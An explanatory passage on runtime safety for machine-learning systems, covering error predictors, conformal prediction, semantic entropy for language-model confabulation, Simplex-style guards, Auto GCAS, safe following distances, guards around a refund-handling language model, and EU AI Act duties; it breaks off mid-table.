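Engineers usually calibrate a trained model by adjusting its confidence figures to fit held-out data, for example by tuning the softmax temperature. This rarely changes which cases the system answers. If the adjustment lowers 95% to 80% and 90% to 72%, the cases keep their order, so a system that answers the half with the highest confidence still answers the same cases. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that improving the curve of accuracy against the share of cases answered requires a score that reorders the cases, and they recommend drawing on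 richer internal features or on several models.

Engineers usually combine several models in an ensemble. They train the same network perhaps five times on the same data, with different random starting values, and average the outputs. The copies usually agree on cases the data cover and often disagree elsewhere. Given a picture of a frog, five cat-and-dog classifiers might assign probabilities of 95%, 40%, 85%, 30% and 90% to "cat". The low average of 68% and the wide spread are both signs that the prediction may be unreliable.

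Five copies take about five times the computation of one. Versions that need less computation use several snapshots from one training run, or run one network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off. In every version, the copies can still give the same wrong answer because they were trained on the same data.

### Learned failure predictors

A more direct approach is to train a second model on examples of the first model's successes and failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a common object detector. They focused on people the detector misses, an error that leaves no output for a monitor to check. They labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it, and safe if it had found everyone.

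Their predictor compares two descriptions of each photograph: the detector's internal activations, and the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Trained layers convert the descriptions into two lists of 64 numbers, e_1 and e_2. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x) = (e_1 · e_2) / (‖e_1‖ ‖e_2‖)

Training aligns the two lists on safe photographs and pushes them apart on unsafe ones. Two random lists of this length are nearly always almost at right angles to each other, which gives a score near 0. The acceptance threshold was 0.843, so an input that produces meaningless numbers should trigger a warning by default.

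The researchers trained the predictor on photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and set its threshold to reject 5% of safe photographs. In 2,693 new photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In those the predictor accepted, the detector found 84.5%. Three methods that detect unfamiliar inputs from the same detector's activations reached at most 65.5%.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because those three methods were trained only on safe photographs. The cosine design contributed little, since an ordinary classifier in its place still reached 83.7%. A predictor trained on the same labels but given only DINO's output reached 69.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining labelled failures with the detector's own activations. The 84.5% also leaves out everyone in the rejected photographs, whom the fallback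 would have to protect.

The predictor helped much less on unfamiliar images. The researchers kept the same threshold and tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On average, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two in three people in the images the predictor accepted. In bad weather, probably the most relevant of the six for a vehicle, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. A simple nearest-neighbour monitor averaged 32.8%, so the new predictor's lead over it shrank from 19 percentage points to 1.4. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results support that figure only for the familiar ones.

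*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a model has found the features it needs. The model locates the four corners of a runway in an image. It divides the image into 256 patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each. The researchers searched these lists for 512 recurring patterns, chosen so that each list can be reproduced fairly closely by combining eight of them. Some patterns correspond to recognisable things, such as runway markings or the colours of a particular simulator.

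The images came from two simulators and two satellite services. Valentin and colleagues classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, and as style if it was concentrated in some of them. The model's final stage placed about 82% of its weight on content. The monitor then estimates the probability that the model can handle an image:

p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

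Here a_j is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The limits on b and β_j make rejection the default, because each pattern can only raise the probability. For instance, with b = −4, the probability is 2% for an image with none of the patterns and 88% for an image with three patterns of weight 2.

The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns. However, the bad images in this test were crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The score therefore shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, which is easier than detecting a misplaced corner. Misplaced corners matter because an error above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The model's median error was 1.9 pixels, but a tail of difficult images raised the average to 4.4. The test did not measure whether the monitor detects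 the errors on those images.

A gap in the data can also affect the split between content and style. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four sources showed only clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear skies would count as content.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

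Suppose a hospital has a scan classifier and 1,000 labelled scans that it kept out of training, and will accept a 10% error rate.

1. For each of the 1,000 calibration scans, engineers compute how badly the model did, for example as one minus the softmax share of the right label.
2. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and calculate 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which they round up to 901. The 901st smallest score is the cut-off.
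3. For a new scan, the system computes the same score for every possible label and returns all the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, the system returns every label with a softmax share of at least 25%. For a scan with shares of 62% for cyst, 30% for tumour and 8% for healthy tissue, it returns cyst and tumour. The hospital might act on the result when the system returns only one label and send the other scans to a radiologist.

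The guarantee assumes that the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans. The score of its right label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The set contains the right label if that score falls in the first 901 places, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. Statisticians call this rate coverage.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If a rare group makes up 5% of the scans and has only 40% coverage, 92.6% coverage of the remaining scans still gives 90% overall. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's progression, where coverage was higher than necessary for the easily predicted majority and too low for high-risk patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the extreme case, where a method reaches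 90% by covering everything it has seen before and failing on everything else.

Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each group they can identify. With a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine calibration cases, and many more for a stable result, so this method cannot help with a group that is absent from the data. Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee the error rate for every individual input.

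The guarantee also stops holding when the data a model sees in service no longer resemble the calibration data. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested eight supply-chain tasks with a 90% coverage target. The models were trained on data up to February 2020, calibrated on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on data from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

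Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, and the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. This supports predicting errors, since the data had changed for every task but only some of the models failed badly. Lee found that coverage losses tended to be larger where a model depended heavily on one variable. This link was strong for the type of decision-tree model in the main experiment and weak for neural networks.

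Lee also tried a version that keeps adjusting its cut-off in service. It restored coverage but made its prediction sets much less informative. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that when predicted ranges are too wide to inform a decision, the system needs a reliable way to abstain.

### Asking a language model the same question repeatedly

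A language model writes free text, so it has no short list of labels to share its confidence between. It does give a probability to each word or part of a word, but a low probability may only mean that there are many ways to phrase the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured uncertainty over meanings:

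1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Find the share p_c of each group c, by adding up the probabilities of its answers or simply counting them, and compute the semantic entropy:

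SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

When the score is calculated from counts alone, ten answers with the same meaning score 0, a five, three and two split among three meanings scores 1.03, and ten answers with different meanings score 2.30. When the score is high, the system can look for a source or decline to answer.

The method is for what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method is not meant for errors that a model makes consistently.

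Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, leaving out the reference passages to make the questions harder. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. They also applied it to biographies by GPT-4, which they split into 150 claims, asking new questions about each. Semantic entropy worked better there than asking the model whether the claim was true. But the step that groups answers by meaning can go wrong. When some answers gave a date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method treated the model as uncertain.

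In September 2025, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* described semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *From Tokens to Semantics*, which tested it on seven sets of questions and tasks, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. With GPT-5.4, the newest of their four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. For 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group, so their semantic entropy was zero.

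Some of this may be due to how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a numerical measure of text similarity, so answers that differed only in one important figure could land in the same group. A version that kept the degrees of similarity scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, where the standard version had done no better than guessing. The wrong answers therefore varied in ways that the grouping hid.

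Word-level probabilities also helped, but they missed many confident errors. Among wrong answers that fell into a single group, 21% to 56% had less word-level uncertainty than a typical right answer. No method was best on every set.

Generating ten answers per question also takes far more compute than generating one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less compute, in which small trained classifiers called probes estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

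### When the error predictor has the same gap

The main objection is that an error predictor learns from errors that people have already found and labelled. If a kind of case is missing from the model's training data, it is probably missing from the predictor's too, because developers often draw both from the same collection. This explanation fits Zimmermann and colleagues' results on cartoons and tattoos. It also fits a comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained a classifier to predict a language model's errors from its internal activity. The classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets.

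More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee meant to hold under any change in the data requires either an assumption about how the data can change or a system that is allowed to abstain.

Supporters can reply that some methods, such as ensembles and semantic entropy, do not need labelled errors, although they do need the model's answers to vary when it is wrong. For other monitors, Guérin and colleagues recommend adding unfamiliar inputs to the test data, which they say error-detection researchers rarely do. This can expose a weak monitor before it enters service, but only on the kinds of input the testers thought to include.

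Designers can also make rejection the default, as both Zimmermann and colleagues and Valentin and colleagues did. This protects against an unfamiliar input if it produces unfamiliar activity inside the network. The cartoons and tattoos often did not produce such activity, since the predictor accepted many images in which the detector had missed people.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the data and the monitors' verdicts throughout service, so that engineers can study the failures the monitors missed and recalibrate the monitors at regular intervals. This would gradually add missing cases to the predictor's data, but only after the system had failed on them. Someone would also have to discover each failure by other means, because the monitor had raised no alarm.

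## The case for guards and fallbacks that do not trust the model

Input checks and error predictors both depend on recognising when a model is likely to be wrong. Supporters of guards assume that these methods will sometimes fail and that the model will be wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so they design the rest of the system to limit the harm a wrong output can do.

The idea is older than modern machine learning. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's judgement and too much morphine can kill. Such pumps typically enforce a waiting time between doses and a limit on the total, so repeated presses do little harm.

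Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and it has supporters in several industries. In aviation, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes methods for overriding an unverified controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published safety rules for automated cars in 2017. In shipping, Christian Agrell, who directs an AI research programme at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that if an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and steers towards a collision, the rest of the system must notice and intervene. He suggests independent monitoring, fixed limits that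 the AI cannot cross, human review of critical decisions and automatic intervention.

This kind of guard does not need a description of the training data or a collection of past errors. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guard does not get harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. They do not consider a guard a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

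The guard must also be independent of the system it guards. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canada's nuclear regulations, which require a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's best-known design, the Simplex architecture, combines three components:

- The complex controller does the normal work. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
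- The simple controller can keep the system safe, even if it does the job slowly or crudely. Engineers verify it in advance.
- The decision module checks each command from the complex controller and chooses which controller to obey. Engineers verify this too.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller could handle.

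The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the system breaks a safety limit, because after that the simple controller may be unable to help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. If a car is two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

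Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a car driving straight at a wall. If the car has speed v and its brakes can slow it at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. A state with distance d to the wall is recoverable if:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

The car, travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s², needs 50 metres to stop. Suppose it is 52 metres from the wall and the decision module checks commands ten times a second.

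1. The complex controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. The decision module predicts the result a tenth of a second later. The car would be moving at 20.2 m/s, 49.99 metres from the wall.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 51.0 metres, so the predicted state is not recoverable.
4. The module discards the command and the simple controller brakes. A tenth of a second later the car is 50.02 metres from the wall and needs 48.02 metres to stop.

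A car that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the module accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and braking always leads to one. This holds regardless of how the complex controller produced its command, so a gap in that controller's training data cannot undermine the guarantee. The guarantee can still fail if speed or distance is measured wrongly, or if the module relies on a wrong assumption about how well the car can brake. For example, on ice that cuts the braking rate to 1 m/s², the same car needs 200 metres to stop.

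Engineers usually add a margin for the time between checks. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, one common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and to switch to the fallback as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

For a more complicated machine, it may be impossible to write the recoverable set as a formula. The decision module can instead simulate the simple controller from each predicted state and check that the simulation ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. The predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies a related method to autonomous vehicles. It computes all the positions the vehicle could reach over a short period and switches controllers if any of them overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's predicted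 positions. The method assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction, so its prediction will be wrong if that vehicle swerves.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. The backup proposes a path, a separate check tests whether the path is safe, and the system stores the last path that passed. If a later proposal fails the check, the system follows the stored path. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. A neural network can therefore serve as the backup if something simpler can check its proposals.

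Abrupt switching has its own costs. A car that can intervene only by braking as hard as possible is unpleasant to ride in, and rapid switching back and forth wears out machinery. Some guards therefore replace the proposed command u_des with the closest command u that still satisfies the safety constraints:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the constraints

The guard then alters the command only as much as it must, at the price of more computation and more mathematics to verify.

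### The record of a guard on fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 F-16 losses or comparable accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

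Auto GCAS takes the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately. If that path would meet the terrain, the system takes over. Its only manoeuvre on the F-16 is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity.

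Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the aircraft's automatic recovery system rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

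The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. Air Combat Command reports that testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures before the Air Force adopted it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* covers the Navy's plans for its Super Hornets and Growlers, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply a system of this type for Israel's F-16s.

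A pilot who was unconscious in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed without the rescue. But a list of rescues is not a controlled experiment, and some of the other pilots might have recovered unaided.

Much of the system's success depended on how rarely it intervened. Its designers put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. To decide how late it could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The resulting rule was that a recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

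This record is better evidence for using the architecture with AI systems than for how well it would work with them. The unverified controller here is a person. The guard AFRL describes locates the ground with GPS and a terrain database, so it does not need a trained model to do so. Pulling up is also nearly always safe when the aircraft is a second or two from hitting the ground. A car has no database of the pedestrians and vehicles around it, so its guard usually has to get that information from a perception model.

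### A formula for safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, includes a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. It assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently:

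d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10 + 0.25 metres while it responds and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

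The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 79 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m |

Cautious values leave large gaps in traffic that other drivers will fill, while optimistic ones weaken the guarantee. But anyone can inspect the chosen values, unlike a threshold on a neural network's activations.

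The guard applies the rule to each vehicle on the perception model's list and brakes if any is too close. Suppose the model misses a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead because the training data did not cover the way it is painted. The list is empty, so there is no v_f to put in the formula and no distance to compare with d_min. The condition "every detected vehicle is far enough away" is therefore true, and the car keeps its speed even though the formula is correct and the software works as built.

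Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such an error a safety-critical miss and propose combining separate sensing systems, which helps only if those systems do not miss the same objects. Ferreira and colleagues make the more general point that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. A laser can measure distance without a trained model, but a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be of little use. The car should stop for a pedestrian but might only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and the laser cannot tell the two apart.

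### Checking safety instead of familiarity

Some monitors test a safety property directly, without checking whether the input is unfamiliar or the model uncertain. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor, for example, flagged 29 of the detector's 31 silent failures. Their framework, FAME, turns written requirements into small programs that check signals as they arrive. When a check fails, the system can stop, switch to a backup or continue with reduced function, for example by slowing down and keeping a greater distance.

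In one of the flagged runs, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby person it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, although Yang and Wang calculate that a true rate of up to 3.6% per run would be consistent with that result.

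The high detection rate is partly a result of how Yang and Wang defined failure. They counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the safety property, and the monitor checked essentially the same property. The monitor also works only if the detector has seen the pedestrian at some point. If a gap in the training data means the detector never sees a person at all, the monitor has no lost track or drop in confidence to detect.

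Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict collisions instead. They argue that an unfamiliar input is often harmless, and show that a small neural network trained to balance a pole on a cart coped, on average, with poles of a different mass. Their monitor uses a second trained model to predict the vehicle's path over the next five time steps, then computes a safety margin:

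ρ = the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle − the minimum safe distance

The monitor raises an alarm if ρ is below a cut-off C, which it keeps adjusting in service with a form of conformal prediction. It increases C after a prediction that was too optimistic and lowers it slightly after each one that was not. In the long run, the true margin falls short of the predicted one by more than C in about 10% of steps, however the inputs change. That is an average over time, so it does not guarantee 90% reliability in the seconds before a crash.

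Lin and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles. A small car steered down corridors using 21 laser readings, some of which the researchers removed or made noisy. A race car trained with one other car on the track and was then tested with up to five. The monitor also retrained its path predictor on cases where the predictor had made large errors. The table shows the hardest conditions of each type.

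| Condition | Violations predicted, before and after retraining | Alarms that were correct, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 56% → 94% | 92% → 76% |
| Heavy laser noise | 96% → 98% | 61% → 79% |
| Five other cars | 97% → 98% | 54% → 59% |

With five readings missing, the original monitor caught little more than half of the violations, so its path predictor also had a gap in its training data until it was given enough examples. After retraining that included data from the new conditions, the monitor predicted nearly all the violations, typically almost five steps ahead, but between a fifth and two fifths of its alarms were false.

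Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle. This keeps the experiment focused on prediction, but it does not test the failure that defeats the following-distance rule.

### Guards for online services

The same design works for software that doesn't control a machine. Sha illustrates it with a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

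Consider a language model that handles refund requests for an online shop. Its developers could surround it with several guards:

- Output checks compare the proposed refund with the shop's records. The order must exist, the customer must have paid for it, and the refund must not exceed the payment. The check should read the database itself and not rely on the model's account of the order.
- Limits on actions cap the damage. If the model can refund at most €200 at a time and 50 times an hour, it cannot lose more than €10,000 an hour, however it goes wrong.
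- Delays make actions reversible. The service might hold a payment for a day, or move deleted files to a folder where staff can recover them. A person approves anything that nobody can undo.
- A circuit breaker disconnects the model when too many of its outputs fail the checks.
- A simpler substitute takes over while the model is disconnected, such as a web form with fixed rules.
- If no substitute can handle the request, the service refuses or passes it to a person.

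Software engineers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical wiring. In normal operation it is closed and requests reach the model. If failures pass a threshold, it opens and sends every request to the fallback. After a set time it becomes "half-open" and lets a few requests through as a test, then closes if they succeed.

Suppose the output checks normally reject 2% of the model's answers, and the breaker opens if they reject 8 or more of the last 100. If errors are independent, the breaker opens by chance in about one of every 1,000 blocks of 100 requests. If a new product launch raises the rejection rate to 10%, it opens in about 79% of blocks. It will not respond to a gap that affects one request in 10,000, because those failures are too spread out to reach the threshold. It also counts only the failures that the other checks detect, so it stays closed even when the model gives many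 plausible wrong answers.

Yang and Wang sketch similar rules for other fields. If an automated trader's exposure over any five minutes reaches a limit, the system slows its orders. Code that a neural network labels safe must also pass a simple scan for known attack patterns. They have tested only the driving example.

### Judgements with no simple check

These guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, where a reliable record exists, or where a fixed limit rules out the worst outcomes. Many of the judgements people give to AI meet none of these conditions. There is no quick test for whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, whether a contract clause is fair, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or whether a summary leaves out the most important point.

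In Yang and Wang's medical example, a rule guards against a model missing a suspicious nodule on a chest X-ray. If the image contains features of a nodule larger than 5 millimetres, the model must give a high probability of cancer or send the case to a second, rule-based system. But applying this rule requires first finding the nodule, which is the task the model failed.

A limit can also miss an error that stays within it. In the earlier dosing example, a maximum dose would block a tenfold overdose, but it would not block a dose that is normal for most patients and harmful to one with weak kidneys.

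Developers can still limit the effects of such a judgement. A hospital might let a scan classifier move urgent cases up a radiologist's queue but never remove a scan from it. If the classifier misses a tumour, the radiologist still looks at the scan, but later than if it had been marked urgent. The hospital gives up most of the labour the classifier might have saved, and it relies on the radiologist not being swayed by the model's ranking. Stopping the system or handing over control can also cause harm, so the choice of fallback needs as much analysis as the guard.

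### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has parts of this approach in its rules for high-risk systems. Those systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as many medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers have to identify data gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act and work out how to address them. The Act sets no figure for "sufficiently representative", and developers can address only the gaps they find.

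Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require them to use it.

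These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. These articles largely exclude cars and civil aircraft, but the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes the separate safety rules for those industries, as EASA has begun to do for aviation.

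## The case for better coverage, restricted use and adaptation

Even when a monitor stops a wrong output, it cannot supply the right one. If a scan classifier has never learned to recognise a rare tumour, even a perfect monitor can only send each scan showing that tumour to a radiologist, and it must keep doing so for as long as the gap remains. Supporters of better coverage therefore put most of their effort into the gap itself, by collecting the missing cases, keeping the system out of conditions it has not learned, or letting the model adjust to new conditions as it runs.

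Restricting use is the quickest of these remedies, and it can work where a monitor has nothing to detect. The dosing model's records omit kidney function, so a hospital could use the model only for patients whose separate blood test shows normal kidneys. This rule works even when the model's input shows no sign of a kidney problem, because the blood test supplies the missing information. Torens and colleagues did something similar when they set tighter limits for their drone's neural network than for the drone itself. Restriction means the system covers fewer cases, and somebody has to know about the gap before writing the rule.

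### Estimating what is still unseen

Developers who collect missing cases need some idea of how many remain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a version of this problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. To use their method, developers sort n cases into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once, f₁:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

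If 10,000 logged driving scenes include 40 kinds that appear only once, there is about a 0.4% chance that a new scene from the same source will be of a kind not in the log. The estimate comes from removing each logged scene in turn and checking whether the other 9,999 include its kind. For exactly 40 scenes, they don't, so new scenes should be of an unseen kind about as often.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the formula on two artificial populations of 100 kinds, one with equal frequencies and the other with steeply falling frequencies. The estimate, averaged over 100 runs, closely followed the true unseen share, but a single estimate can be further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n cases, which means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 cases. The error is usually much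 smaller when few kinds appear only once.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Fleet data often break this assumption. A car that films one fallen tree for ten seconds at ten frames a second records it 100 times. Fallen trees then no longer count as a kind seen once, so the estimate drops, even though the car encountered only one. Counting encounters instead of frames helps. The formula cannot correct for a change of source, such as when a company logs its scenes in Arizona and then opens a service in Norway.

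The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divided 1,533 short recordings of body movement into 14 kinds by activity alone. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement as well made 78. Their measure, B, is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples, which includes thinly covered kinds as well as unseen ones. With a still finer division and τ = 5, they estimated B at about 95%. They found much the same among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

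The 95% figure should be treated with some caution. For these results, Pal and colleagues used each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives kinds they never saw a probability of zero. The figure therefore describes how thinly the sample is spread across the kinds, and almost any collection would look thin if it were divided finely enough. The 1,533 recordings also came from only two people, and each five-second recording starts 2.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring recordings overlap and are far from independent.

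Their formula for accuracy is useful whatever the right division is:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on thinly covered kinds

Suppose 10% of cases are of kinds that the training data covers thinly, and a model is right on 60% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%. Raising its accuracy on the thinly covered kinds to 90% would add 3 percentage points, while making it perfect on the rest would add only 1.8.

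Good–Turing estimates how often new kinds of cases turn up, but a model may handle a new kind correctly. The rule of three bounds the failure rate itself. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 failure-free landings, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

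This rule assumes independent trials that match the conditions of service, an unchanged system, and testers who notice every failure. Strictly, the count must restart after each retraining. The bound is also an average across conditions. If 100 of 10,000 failure-free trials took place in snow, the overall bound is 0.03%, but the bound for snow alone is 3%.

### Known and unknown hazards on the road

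ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the car-industry standard for functions that are insufficient even though nothing has malfunctioned. It applies to everything from basic driver assistance to full automation. The standard focuses on the problem of unknown cases, and it sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

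| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
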